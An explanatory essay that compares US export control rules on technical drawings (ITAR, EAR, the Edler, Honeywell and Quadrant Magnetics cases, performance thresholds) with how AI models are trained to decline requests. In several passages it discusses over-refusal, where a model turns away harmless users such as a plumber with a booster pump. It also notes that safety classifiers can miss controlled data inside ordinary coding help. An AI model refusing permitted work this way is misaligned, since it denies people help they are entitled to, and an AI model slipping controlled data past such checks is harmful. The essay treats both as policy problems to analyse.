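# What export control law on technical data can teach model refusal boundaries

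## Export controls on information, and how AI models decline requests

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or information can leave a country or reach a foreigner inside it. Much of the system covers weapons and machinery, but a large part covers drawings, blueprints, test procedures and the advice engineers give one another. Developers of AI models have recently faced a similar problem. Their models can explain, correct or complete an engineering drawing, and the developers must decide which of those requests a model should decline.

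Before the 1940s, the US government restricted exports mainly in wartime, in emergencies or when other countries were in conflict, as Judge Millett recounted in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Congress enacted the first comprehensive peacetime controls in 1949 and has revised them repeatedly since. The Commerce Department's current statute, enacted in 2018, directs the President and the Secretary of Commerce to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm US national security, and other items where necessary for foreign policy or international obligations.

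The same controls cover information because a design can help a foreign army more than the finished object can. A state that obtains the drawings, tolerances and test procedures for a radar set can build more sets, repair them and perhaps improve on them. It is also impossible to recall a drawing once a copy exists abroad.

### Two regimes and their lists

The United States has two main export control regimes. One is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them. According to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the list's categories usually start with complete items, followed by major systems, parts, and then the technical data and services directly related to them. So the drawings of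 a listed weapon are also on the list. Anyone who wants to export the weapon or its drawings must first get DDTC's approval, unless an exemption applies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to its *General Information*, the EAR cover purely civilian items and some military items that do not warrant control under the ITAR, as well as the "dual-use" items (those with both civil and military uses) that people often describe as the subject of the regulations. The Commerce Control List gives technical descriptions of the items that BIS has singled out. Everything else under the EAR is labelled EAR99, which would normally include an ordinary garden pump. Only a relatively small percentage of exports under the EAR require a licence application, because so many items are off the list or need a licence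 for only a few countries.

The Commerce rules are very long. BIS defends the length on the grounds that detailed technical parameters supply "precise, objective criteria", so exporters can usually work out for themselves whether they need a licence. Broader and more subjective criteria would leave them dependent on rulings by officials. People who write refusal rules for AI models face a similar choice between detailed and broad criteria.

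### A drawing on a screen

Suppose an engineer in Ohio turns her monitor to show a colleague the production drawing of a part on the Commerce Control List. The colleague is a Canadian citizen on a work visa who was once a citizen of Iran. The engineer has exported the drawing to Canada, even though it never left the room. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats visual inspection by a foreign person as enough to "release" technology, and it counts a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

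She needed a licence only if she would have needed one to send the same drawing to Canada. She would not have needed one for a colleague with a green card, because the rule excludes permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). When an employer has to apply, BIS asks for one named individual's passport, visa, education, jobs and military service, an explanation of any gaps in the résumé, and exactly what the person will do with the information. Its policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion to other uses or users and the employer accepts the conditions.

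If the part had been on the Munitions List, the engineer would have exported the drawing to Iran as well as to Canada. The ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the foreign person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations. Under the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, oral, visual and documentary disclosures all need a licence, whether in person, by telephone or by electronic means. Universities have to teach this to their staff, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can occur.

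Suppose the engineer mistakenly believed her colleague was American. To convict her of a crime under the EAR, a prosecutor would have to prove that she acted wilfully. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Civil penalties carry strict liability, which means she could be penalized for the violation whatever she knew. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

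Courts have twice upheld the Commerce Department's power to punish export violations committed unknowingly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the airline had bought three American signal generators in Germany and unwittingly flown them to Tehran without a licence. The department fined it $100,000, then the statutory maximum, and suspended its export privileges. The judges accepted that the department could punish an innocent mistake, but they sent the case back for a reasoned decision on the size of the penalty, which could take the airline's ignorance into account.

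The FedEx case is closer to the situation of a company that runs an automated service. In 2017, BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for helping to ship aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on its list of restricted recipients. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a shipment only when the recipient's name exactly matched the full name on the list, even if the address was identical or nearly so. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then later sued to challenge strict liability and lost. The ruling is narrower than it may look, because Congress had ruled out ordinary judicial review and FedEx had to show that the department had plainly overstepped its powers. Still, missing near matches is a familiar failure in filters, and under strict liability the company is responsible for it.

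### How a model comes to decline a request

Developers produce most of a model's refusals through training. They first train the model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage it will continue almost any text. In further training, people or other models compare candidate answers to the same request, and the model is adjusted towards the kind they prefer. For a dangerous request, the preferred answer declines or gives only the harmless part. This training produces a tendency to decline rather than a fixed rule. The model does not ordinarily check a request against a list of forbidden items before it replies, and a change in wording can change the outcome.

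Developers decide which answers to prefer and write those decisions down. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, and a longer document may describe how the model should behave and why. Human raters and automated graders can use these documents to judge answers, and a developer may also give the model instructions drawn from them at the start of each conversation.

Many developers add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that only sort material into categories. One may screen what the user sends and another what the main model writes. Each scores how likely the material is to belong to a prohibited category, and above a set threshold the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer, even if the main model would have answered. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a commentary on law and policy, warns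 that safety systems may stop an open request for bomb-making instructions but miss controlled technical data inside what looks like ordinary coding help.

Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but also leads to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A plumber who uploads the diagram of a booster pump, which raises the water pressure in a tall building, may get no answer because "booster" also appears in texts about rockets. Over-refusal is easy to overlook because the plumber goes elsewhere for help, whereas a dangerous answer may be reported in the news.

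Ideally, a developer would weigh this downside against uplift, meaning how much an answer adds to what the user could do with other resources, such as a textbook, a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. Uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the answer. A paragraph on how a turbine works may help a student but not a turbine engineer, who may instead need a single missing dimension that would be useless to the student. Developers can estimate uplift by having people attempt a task with and without the model's help, but during a conversation the model has only the request, the drawing and whatever the user has chosen to disclose.

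### Six tasks, one pump

"Interpret this diagram" covers nearly everything people ask of a drawing. These requests can be separated into six tasks, ordered roughly by how much the model has to contribute. An invented cross-section of a small water pump, with a few labels and dimensions and one or two mistakes, will serve as the example.

| Task | What the model does with the pump drawing |
|---|---|
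| Identify the object | It names a centrifugal water pump, cut through the middle. |
| Read out labels and dimensions | It reports an impeller (the spinning wheel) 120 mm across and a shaft of 16 mm. |
| Explain how it works | Water enters at the centre, the impeller throws it outwards, and the widening casing turns its speed into pressure. |
| Find faults | The drawing puts the 16 mm shaft into a bearing with a 15 mm hole. |
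| Fill in missing values | The drawing gives no gap between impeller and casing, and the model proposes one. |
| Convert the drawing into manufacturing instructions | The model lists the metal to buy and the cuts in order, and writes the program for the machine tool. |

Reading out the dimensions repeats what is already on the sheet. An explanation draws on general knowledge found in any textbook on pumps. When the model proposes a gap, it gives the user something that is not on the sheet and may not be in a textbook either. The manufacturing instructions bring the user close to a working object.

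The ladder does not rank the tasks by danger. Someone with an unlabelled photograph of a part from a foreign missile might gain more from having it identified than a machinist would from a list of cuts he could have written himself. The object matters at least as much as the task. The basic explanation of the water pump may hardly change for a pump that feeds fuel to a missile engine, since a spinning wheel throws liquid outwards in both. But the right gap between wheel and casing in the missile pump may have taken a team of engineers years to find.

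Export control law lists the objects it covers and defines which information about them needs a licence. Could a model use the same distinctions to decide which objects to be careful about, and how much to say about them?

Export law raises two questions for AI developers. The first is whether it already binds them, so that a model's answer to a user abroad may be an unlicensed export. The Just Security commentary argues that it can be. The second is whether the law is a good guide to what a model should refuse, which a developer could ask even if the law did not apply to it. A rule that binds a company may still be a poor guide to which answers do harm. Developers may also find a sensible line, reached by officials over decades of disputes, in a rule that has no legal force over chatbots.

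Export law differs from model refusals in ways that call for caution about copying it. It depends on who receives the information, while a model must often respond without reliable information about who is asking. Under the EAR, passing technology from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person, so a drawing that needs a licence for a Canadian engineer may need none for an American with violent plans. Some EAR controls exist only to protect the country from shortages of commodities, which have no bearing on whether an answer is dangerous. Export officials also have more time than a model, which usually has to respond within seconds. When an exporter is unsure whether an item belongs on the Munitions List, DDTC consults other departments and considers the item's form, function and performance. It must give a preliminary response within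 ten working days, and the applicant may ask it to speed up only after 45 days without a final answer.

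## Blueprints and drawings under US arms rules: Edler, Honeywell and Quadrant Magnetics

A military drawing needs a State Department licence only if it contains technical data, and the ITAR define that term by what people can do with the information. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines it as information "required for" any of ten activities involving a defense article, which is the ITAR's name for an item on the Munitions List. The ten are designing, developing, modifying, producing, manufacturing, assembling, testing, operating, maintaining and repairing the article.

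Repair and operation count as much as manufacture in that list. A wiring diagram that lets a mechanic trace a fault in a missile launcher is technical data, and so is the drawing a factory used to build it. A model that only helped find the fault would be handling the same legal category of information as one that wrote the program for the machine tool.

The definition does not explain "required". The word could cover anything that would help with one of the ten activities, or only what a person could not do without. The EAR give the same word a narrower meaning, tied to performance thresholds, but the ITAR text mentions no threshold. The distance between two bolt holes can therefore qualify as technical data if someone needs it to make the part, even though it is neither clever nor secret.

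The definition lists blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, instructions and documentation as examples of the forms technical data can take. The information matters more than its form, so a table of a drawing's dimensions holds the same data as the drawing. The definition also covers classified information about military items, software directly related to defense articles, and anything under an invention secrecy order, which the government uses to forbid an inventor from disclosing a patent application.

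The definition of technical data excludes several kinds of information, including general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The textbook formula for the stress in a beam is such a principle, but the result an engineer gets by putting a particular missile fin's dimensions into it is not. A model that explains the formula therefore stays within the exclusion, but may go outside it by calculating the stress in that fin.

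The definition also leaves out basic marketing information on function or purpose, and general system descriptions. Examples are a brochure stating that a radar tracks aircraft in bad weather, and a block diagram with arrows joining an antenna, a transmitter, a receiver and a display. But the definition doesn't specify how detailed a diagram can be before it stops being general. It also excludes information in the public domain, under a separate test. None of these exclusions has the precise technical parameters that BIS praises in its own rules, so exporters and courts have had to work out the limits case by case.

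### Edler and the link to a particular weapon

An earlier, far broader version of the rule covered unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt for use, in making or operating arms. That could include most of what engineering students learn. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide how literally to read the rule.

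Edler had contracted to help a French aerospace firm with a tape-wrapping technique. The State Department refused a licence, but Edler went ahead anyway. A jury convicted the company and Vernon Edler. The trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution, according to Judge Ely's opinion for the appeals court.

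The appeals court reversed the convictions and ordered a new trial. It was concerned that a literal reading of the rule would restrict scientific exchange protected by the First Amendment, so it read the rule as covering only data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If the information had both peaceful and military uses, as Edler said its technique did, the court held that the defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

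A model can often apply the first of these limits from the drawing alone, because a drawing of a part for a named missile shows its connection to a listed article. Intended use is much harder to judge. The court made it decisive for information with both civil and military uses, and a model can infer the least about the user's purpose from drawings of that kind.

Three years later, while rewriting the rule, the State Department asked the Justice Department whether the new text was constitutional. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* accepted that the State Department could require licences when exporters arrange to help foreign enterprises acquire or use technology. A later Justice Department memorandum explained that this point followed *Edler*. The Justice Department also warned that officials could still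 apply the revised rule in unconstitutional ways, and advised the State Department to narrow the text rather than leave that to judges. The phrase "directly related" in today's Munitions List, for example in the eCFR's entry for firearms, is close to the court's wording in *Edler*.

### Honeywell's requests for quotes

Neither of *Edler*'s limits would have helped Honeywell much, because its drawings showed parts for particular military aircraft and engines. Honeywell sent them to foreign suppliers to get price quotes and later made two voluntary disclosures to the State Department, according to Shipman & Goodwin's *Honeywell's Multi-million Dollar Settlement Underscores Costs of Export Violations* (2021). The company identified 71 controlled drawings that it had sent to Taiwan, China, Canada and Ireland between July 2011 and October 2015, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with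 security clearances. The State Department included 65 of them in its complaint. The settlement also covered unauthorized transfers involving Mexico, according to Defense Mirror's *Honeywell Fined $13 Million Civil Penalty for U.S. Arms Export Control Violations*.

The State Department described the drawings as engineering prints showing "dimensions, geometries, and layouts for manufacturing castings and finished parts". Selinger (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes that some showed engine parts for the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the B-1B bomber. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Honeywell fined millions of dollars for alleged violations of ITAR* (2021) adds the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Abrams tank to the weapons involved. The law firm Barnes Richardson notes that the prints in the second disclosure came under Munitions List entries VIII(i) and XIX(g). These entries cover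 technical data for aircraft and gas turbine engines, respectively.

Honeywell agreed in May 2021 to pay a civil penalty of $13 million. The State Department suspended $5 million of it on condition that the company spend that money on better compliance. The agreement ran for three years, and an outside official had to oversee Honeywell's compliance for at least the first 18 months.

The State Department said that the transfers of drawings had harmed national security. Honeywell denied this and said that the technology was "commercially available throughout the world" and that it had shared no detailed manufacturing or engineering expertise, according to a second report in Military & Aerospace Electronics (2021). The case ended in a settlement, so no court weighed either claim. Honeywell may well be right about expertise, since a print can give the finished shape of a casting without explaining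 how to pour the metal. But the print would still meet the definition of technical data, which covers the information needed to make a part even if it doesn't include the maker's expertise.

Companies now give AI agents ordinary office work, such as asking suppliers for quotes. An agent that emails a supplier a drawing may have no reason to treat the message as dangerous, because nobody has asked how to make a weapon.

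### Quadrant's magnets

Honeywell did not contest that its drawings were controlled, but Quadrant Magnetics, a small company in Louisville, Kentucky, disputed for more than three years whether the drawings in its case were.

In November 2022 the Justice Department announced charges against Quadrant and three of its employees for wire fraud, smuggling and violations of the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR. The indictment alleged that between January 2012 and December 2018 they had sent about 70 drawings to a company in China without a licence. The drawings belonged to two American companies and related to parts for aircraft, submarines, radars, tanks and missiles, according to JD Supra. Quadrant's Chinese affiliate made the magnets and shipped them back. Prosecutors said Quadrant then repackaged them under its own labels, hiding their origin from customers. Magnets in US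 military equipment must come from the United States or an approved country, and China is not one. The Justice Department (2023) charged Hang Sun, who it said operated both Quadrant and the Chinese manufacturer, in a separate indictment.

No entry on the Munitions List names these magnets. The government's case rested on a catch-all for parts "specially designed" for listed equipment. Roughly, a part qualifies if someone developed it for use in a listed item, unless one of several exceptions applies. Quadrant relied on the exception for parts with a commercial equivalent. The equivalent must have the same function and performance, and much the same form and fit, and manufacturers must already produce it for products that are not on the list. If the magnets were not specially designed, drawings of them were not technical data.

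Quadrant argued that nobody could apply this test, because neodymium and samarium-cobalt magnets are in countless commercial products and an exporter would have to compare its own magnet with all of them. Trade Law Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR 'Specially Designed' Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024) quotes the company's claim that the government would need "an omniscience surpassing even ChatGPT" to find the equivalents.

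Prosecutors replied with evidence specific to Quadrant and its magnets. The drawings carried prominent ITAR warnings. When GE Aviation, a customer, asked a Quadrant employee whether an off-the-shelf magnet could fill its order, he said he did not think so. He explained that the magnet "was not an easy part to make", mostly because of what Quadrant did to the material. In 2017 GE Aviation asked the State Department for a formal ruling on its magnet, and the department found that it was specially designed for defense articles. According to the government, Quadrant meanwhile wrote to GE Aviation denying that it had sent any technical data about the magnets to China.

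In July 2024, Judge David Hale sided with the government on the main point. He held that the regulations give companies fair notice that an exporter who cannot show that the exception applies needs a licence. The prosecution did not have to prove that no equivalent magnet existed, and the defendants could raise the exception at trial. The exporter bears the risk when it is unclear whether the exception applies. A model that adopted the same presumption would decline to discuss any part that might have a military origin until the user proved otherwise. It would turn away many people asking about ordinary magnets, since neither they nor the model could search every commercial product for an equivalent.

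The judge did narrow the case later that month. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that he dismissed a smuggling charge because the smuggling law covers only physical goods, and the defendants had emailed the schematics. Briseño (2025), in *Magnetics Co. Loses Constitutional Grounds Dismissal Bid*, reports that in February 2025 he again refused to dismiss the licensing charges on vagueness grounds, saying the argument needed more examination at trial.

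That examination never finished. Two former executives, Phil Pascoe and Scott Tubbs, pleaded guilty in February 2025. Law360's *USA v. Pascoe, et al* (2025) reports that their plea deals provided for three years in prison. They admitted sending the drawings to China without a licence, according to the Louisville television station WDRB. The charges against the third employee, a former accounting manager, were to be dismissed if she stayed out of trouble for six months. Quadrant went to trial on 11 March. Magnetics Magazine's *Mistrial Declared in Federal Case Against Quadrant Magnetics* reports that the judge declared a mistrial six days later because prosecutors had not disclosed all the evidence relevant to the defence. According to Export Compliance Daily, prosecutors had handed over thousands of pages just before and during the trial.

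Prosecutors could have tried the company again, but in December 2025 it agreed to plead guilty. In the *Quadrant Magnetics LLC Plea Agreement* (2025), it admitted conspiring to send controlled technical drawings to China and, in an unrelated count, conspiring to obtain a visa by fraud. It agreed to pay $2,332,515.25, including $500,000 for the visa count, and to destroy the disputed drawings it held in China. It also agreed to stay out of Defense Department contracts, except for sales of off-the-shelf products, during two years of supervised release.

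The agreement describes the magnets as having "no commercial equivalents identified" during the conspiracy. This means only that nobody found an equivalent, which is consistent with Quadrant's complaint that nobody could have searched properly. No jury decided whether the drawings were technical data.

### Title blocks and warnings

The ITAR warnings on Quadrant's drawings helped the prosecution because they suggested that the company knew it was sending controlled drawings. Such warnings usually sit in or near the title block, the ruled box in a corner of an engineering drawing. The box normally gives the part's name and number, the design's owner, the revision, the scale and the default tolerances. It may also name the larger assembly the part belongs to, and sometimes the aircraft. Without that information, a reader may not be able to tell that a plain metal ring is part of a missile.

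Drawings made under US military contracts often carry one of six distribution statements as well:

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone, because the government has approved it for public release |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its US contractors |
| E | The Defense Department only |
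| F | Only recipients whom the responsible office approves |

More people can see a document marked C than one marked B, so the letters are not in order of strictness. An office may also use B to F for reasons other than export control, such as protecting a contractor's trade secrets. If a document is export-controlled, its owner should add a separate warning that cites the export statutes.

These marks are meant for a system in which someone checks the recipient. A Defense Department directive requires a contractor that wants export-controlled data to certify that the person receiving it is a US citizen or permanent resident located in the United States. The contractor must also explain why it needs the data, in enough detail for officials to judge whether its later requests fit the same purpose. "Distribution Statement D" on an uploaded drawing shows a model that someone once restricted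 the drawing, but not whether the user is one of the contractor's own engineers doing routine work.

A missing mark doesn't prove that a drawing is uncontrolled, because the legal definition depends on the information, not the label. A user may crop the corner before uploading the image, a subcontractor may redraw the part on its own template, or the company that made the drawing may have misjudged it. Government lawyers also made a mistake during the Quadrant case, when they accidentally posted an unredacted report with information about the sensitive technical data on PACER, the federal courts' public records system. A mark doesn't prove that a drawing is controlled either, since a cautious company can stamp a warning on every sheet it produces, including those with no controlled data.

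It is therefore reasonable for a model to take more care when a drawing has a restrictive mark, but a missing mark should not make it much less careful. A rule that relied on marks alone would mostly stop honest users, because they don't remove them.

Cybersecurity rules can also require companies to protect such drawings. In December 2025 the manufacturer Swiss Automation settled claims that it had failed to give technical drawings the cybersecurity protection its defence work required. A whistleblower had also accused it of emailing controlled technical data without encryption, but Crowell & Moring pointed out that the settlement did not mention the ITAR.

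### Asking for a ruling

In 2017 GE Aviation asked the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, DDTC's formal ruling on an item whose status is in doubt. The applicant submits the product's specifications, its history and a description of what it does. If DDTC rules that a part belongs on the Munitions List, the ruling usually settles the status of its production drawings too.

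The regulations require DDTC to send a preliminary response quickly but set no deadline for the final answer, so a company unsure whether the rules cover a single magnet can expect to wait at least several weeks. An applicant who disagrees with the answer can appeal, which can add up to 30 days.

Rulings help less if other exporters cannot see them. In 2009 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed an export conviction over a riflescope. DDTC had concluded that the scope was made to military specifications but had not said so publicly, and the government failed to prove that the defendant knew the scope was on the list. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly* (2009) reports that the court accepted it might be a "fool's errand" to list every such scope. A model has the same difficulty as that defendant, because its training may cover the text of the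 Munitions List thoroughly without including how officials have classified the part in question.

### One bracket at four levels of detail

A hypothetical aluminium bracket will show where the definition begins to apply. It carries the hinge of a small access door on the F-35. Its designers developed it for that aircraft alone, and it has no commercial equivalent.

| What the sheet shows | Likely status under the ITAR |
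|---|---|
| Brochure sketch: the aircraft in outline, with an arrow to the door and the words "quick access for maintenance" | Outside, as basic marketing information |
| Labelled diagram: door, hinge, bracket and latch, with arrows for how the door swings | Probably outside, as a general system description |
| Dimensioned drawing: a bracket 120 mm long, with two 8 mm holes 80 mm apart | Probably technical data |
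| Production drawing: the same bracket with its alloy, heat treatment and finish, and holes between 8.000 and 8.015 mm | Technical data |

The definition begins to apply somewhere between the labelled diagram and the dimensioned drawing, at the point where a reader could use the sheet to make or repair the bracket, not just understand it. The dimensioned drawing counts even though a machinist would have to guess the alloy and the holes might come out too loose. It gives the spacing of the holes, which the machinist needs, and the definition does not require a sheet to be complete. The labelled diagram could also count if someone added the order in which to remove the bolts, because maintenance is one of the ten activities.

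A model can cross that line during a conversation. Suppose a user uploads the labelled diagram and asks for likely dimensions. A model that suggests 120 mm and 80 mm from general knowledge of hinges has described a plausible bracket, but probably not the F-35's. But if it works out the real dimensions from a photograph with a ruler in it, it has produced the information the drawing would have held.

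Many engineers would object that a door bracket is trivial, since any competent machine shop could design one in an afternoon and nobody could hurt anyone with it. The ITAR partly address this objection. The "specially designed" test excludes common hardware such as screws, washers, springs and wire, even when a manufacturer makes them for a weapon. It also excludes parts with commercial equivalents. The catch-all for aircraft parts covers only a short list of aircraft, including the B-1B, the F-22, the F-35 and later versions of the F/A-18. Most unlisted parts for other military aircraft fall under the Commerce Department's rules.

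The bracket is still controlled after all these exceptions because an air force can lose the use of an aircraft for lack of a cheap part. After its 1979 revolution, Iran kept flying the F-14 fighters it had bought from the United States. For decades it had to find or copy the spares, so even a drawing of a simple bracket would have been useful to its mechanics.

The bracket drawing would have been almost useless to anyone without an F-14. Such a drawing is dangerous in the hands of states that own the aircraft or want to copy it, and a model's developer may reasonably want to keep production drawings from them. But most people who ask a model about a bracket don't have a fighter aircraft, so the ITAR line is a better guide to what helps an air force than to what helps one person do harm.

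## Performance thresholds in dual-use rules: the 400 MHz example

The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items start from a definition about as broad as the ITAR's. In BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can take almost any form, including blueprints, drawings, photographs, diagrams, computer-aided design files and speech. Nearly every engineering drawing, even one of a garden pump, therefore contains technology.

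Most of that technology is not on the Commerce Control List, whose entries generally cover only the technology "required" for a listed product. Companies asked BIS to add "required" to the definition of technology as well, but BIS (2016) refused because its rules also apply to unlisted technology, which is classified as EAR99, like the pump itself.

The last example of technology is information "revealed through visual inspection". BIS first proposed "gleaned" instead of "revealed", but a commenter objected that what people can glean depends on their ability, which is "unknowable and unquantifiable". The change makes sense for a rule that officials have to enforce. But a developer estimating uplift can't ignore ability, because a model may work out far more from a photograph than its user could.

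### Development, production and use

"Development" covers everything before serial production, from design research and layouts to prototype testing. "Production" covers all stages of manufacture, including assembly, inspection and quality assurance. A layout sketch for a new machine is therefore development technology, and the sheet an inspector uses to check finished parts is production technology.

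"Use" is much narrower than in ordinary speech. It means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS reads the "and" literally, so information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities. A manual that explains how to install, run and repair a machine, but not how to overhaul or refurbish it, falls outside an entry that controls "use" technology. Many entries instead name particular activities, often joined by "or". Repair instructions alone may then need a licence, as they may under the ITAR.

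BIS declined to spell out the six-activity rule in the regulations because, it said, "and" already expressed it. It explained the rule in a list of frequently asked questions instead, so an exporter or a model that reads only the regulations could easily miss it. The Commerce Control List also uses double quotation marks to alert readers to defined terms, according to the eCFR. If someone strips out those marks while preparing the text for a computer, the model could miss that "use" has a special meaning.

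The rule also works poorly for conversations. A user could ask about installation on Monday and overhaul on Friday, and have answers on all six activities within a few weeks. A model that judged each message separately would hardly ever classify a request as involving "use" technology.

### Technologies A to E

The EAR define "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In the regulation's example, an imaginary product X is controlled only if it operates at 400 MHz (400 million cycles per second) or above.

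| Production technologies used | What the manufacturer can make | Which are "required" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Product X at no more than 399 MHz | None |
| A, B, C, D and E | Product X at 400 MHz or above | D and E |

A, B and C do not become "required" when the manufacturer combines them with D and E, even if the faster product depends on them. This holds even if A, B and C took decades to develop and D is a small change to one step, because the only criterion in the example is whether a technology takes the product past the threshold, regardless of its difficulty or cost.

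D and E also stay controlled when a manufacturer uses them to make lower-performance products. Under the General Technology Note, in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, required technology remains controlled "even when applicable to a product controlled at a lower level". If a company used D to make a slower, more reliable product, D would still be controlled as technology for the fast one.

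Under the note, once an exporter may send a product abroad, a licence exception generally lets it send the minimum technology the customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair that product. The exception excludes development and production technology, and covers "use" technology only as far as the customer needs it for safe and efficient use. A model could follow a similar rule by helping a machine's owner run it safely without explaining how to build another. The model would usually have to rely on the user's claim to own the machine.

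In June 2015 BIS proposed a formal definition of "peculiarly responsible". Under it, anything used to develop, produce or repair an item would have qualified unless one of several exceptions applied. Twelve commenters objected that this was confusing and would greatly expand the controls. BIS agreed. In its final rule a year later, it dropped the definition and slightly reworded the example instead.

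The example has a clean break between 399 and 400 MHz, but engineering often advances in small steps. Suppose a product runs at 360 MHz and engineers find ten separate refinements, each worth 5 MHz. All ten give 410 MHz, and any eight are enough to reach 400. No single refinement is decisive, since the manufacturer could drop any one of them and still reach the threshold. If none of the ten counts as "required", the whole package can be exported freely. If all ten do, the law controls refinements that would each, alone, leave the product 35 MHz short. A model faces the same problem when a user asks for one refinement at a time.

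BIS has a more practical method for classifying the technology behind two versions of one product. In its example, a company makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional or different technology for the military switch falls under the stricter entry. A model could similarly list the differences between two drawings, but users usually upload only one.

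### Forty dimensions and one tolerance

Suppose the list controls milling machines whose table returns to the same position to within 1 micrometre. A company's standard machine achieves 3 micrometres and its new one 0.8. In the new machine, a housing holds the bearings for the screw that moves the table. Forty dimensions on the housing's drawing, such as the overall length and bolt-hole spacing, are the same as on the standard machine. The only change is a tighter tolerance on the bearing seat, the surface that holds the bearing in place. The company's tests show that this change accounts for the whole improvement.

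The forty dimensions are like technologies A, B and C, and the tolerance is like D. The company may need a licence to send the complete sheet abroad, but it could blank out the tolerance and send the rest. A model that followed the same rule would read out the bolt spacing, check that the oil channels meet and explain why the screw needs bearings at both ends. It would refuse only to give the missing tolerance. The ITAR are far stricter with the F-35 bracket, whose hole spacing alone probably makes the drawing technical data.

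This is the most attractive feature of the dual-use rule for a model's developer, because it limits a refusal to the detail that makes the difference and leaves the rest of the drawing open to students, machinists and repairers. It also resembles a measure of uplift, since it compares what a manufacturer can make with and without that detail. But the comparison assumes a hypothetical manufacturer who already has everything else. A real user may have had the tolerance for years, or may own no machine that can work to it. The EAR's definition of "build-to-print technology" covers drawings that are sufficient for an "inherently capable" user to make a part without the designer's methods or detailed manufacturing know-how. The same drawing may be of little use to a workshop without that capability.

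The model would first have to find the tolerance that matters. The threshold applies to the complete machine, and a drawing of one housing may not give that machine's performance. A tight tolerance stands out, but its purpose might be to reduce noise or make the bearing last longer. The company knew which tolerance mattered because it had built and measured both machines. A model can guess from general engineering knowledge, but the guess may be wrong in either direction. A sales brochure that gives the table's repeatability as 0.8 micrometres would make it easier to recognise the machine as listed, but it would not show which dimension made that repeatability possible.

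BIS has suggested a rough test that depends less on measurement. While discussing which system descriptions should fall outside its rules, it wrote that a "fairly reliable" sign was whether the owner would readily share the information with competitors. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* likewise describe most technologies under the EAR as proprietary. The machine's maker would probably not mind a competitor knowing the bolt spacing, but it would mind about the bearing seat. A model can often make that guess. But companies also keep many harmless things from competitors, so a developer who used only this test would cause a good deal of over-refusal.

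A narrow refusal can itself reveal sensitive information. If a model answers forty questions about the housing and declines the forty-first, the user learns which dimension matters, something that might otherwise have taken months of testing. The developer could have the model decline questions about every fine tolerance on the sheet. This would hide the important one but also turn away more people with ordinary questions.

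A machine that repeats its movements to within 1.1 micrometres is nearly as useful to an arms factory as one that repeats them to within 0.9, even if the control threshold falls between them. Exporters need an exact figure, but a model could become gradually more careful as a request approaches the listed performance.

### Entries without a number

Many entries on the Commerce Control List have no numerical threshold like 400 MHz. One covers certain aircraft "specially designed for a military use", without any minimum speed, range or payload. BIS explains that the controlled characteristic is the military use, so any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military is "required", "regardless of significance".

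Suppose the bracket from the F-35's access door had instead been designed only for an older fighter whose parts come under the Commerce rules. However simple the bracket, its drawing could therefore still need a licence if no exception applied. The dual-use rule is selective only where the control list specifies a performance level or a function.

A garage door opener shows how the rules select items by function. One entry controls equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener also sends a signal that triggers another device, and someone could connect it to a charge. BIS still places it outside the entry, because its range is short and its encoding is less advanced than such equipment usually needs. The opener lacks the "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function that BIS expects of a peculiarly responsible property.

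This result makes sense for trade, and mostly for models too. Someone who uploads an opener's circuit diagram is almost certainly trying to fix a door. But a short range and simple encoding might be enough for a bomb maker, so a model shouldn't help a user who has mentioned an explosive charge just because the entry doesn't cover the opener. That mention makes the request dangerous, even though the same diagram would be harmless in another conversation.

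### The Wassenaar, EU and UK texts

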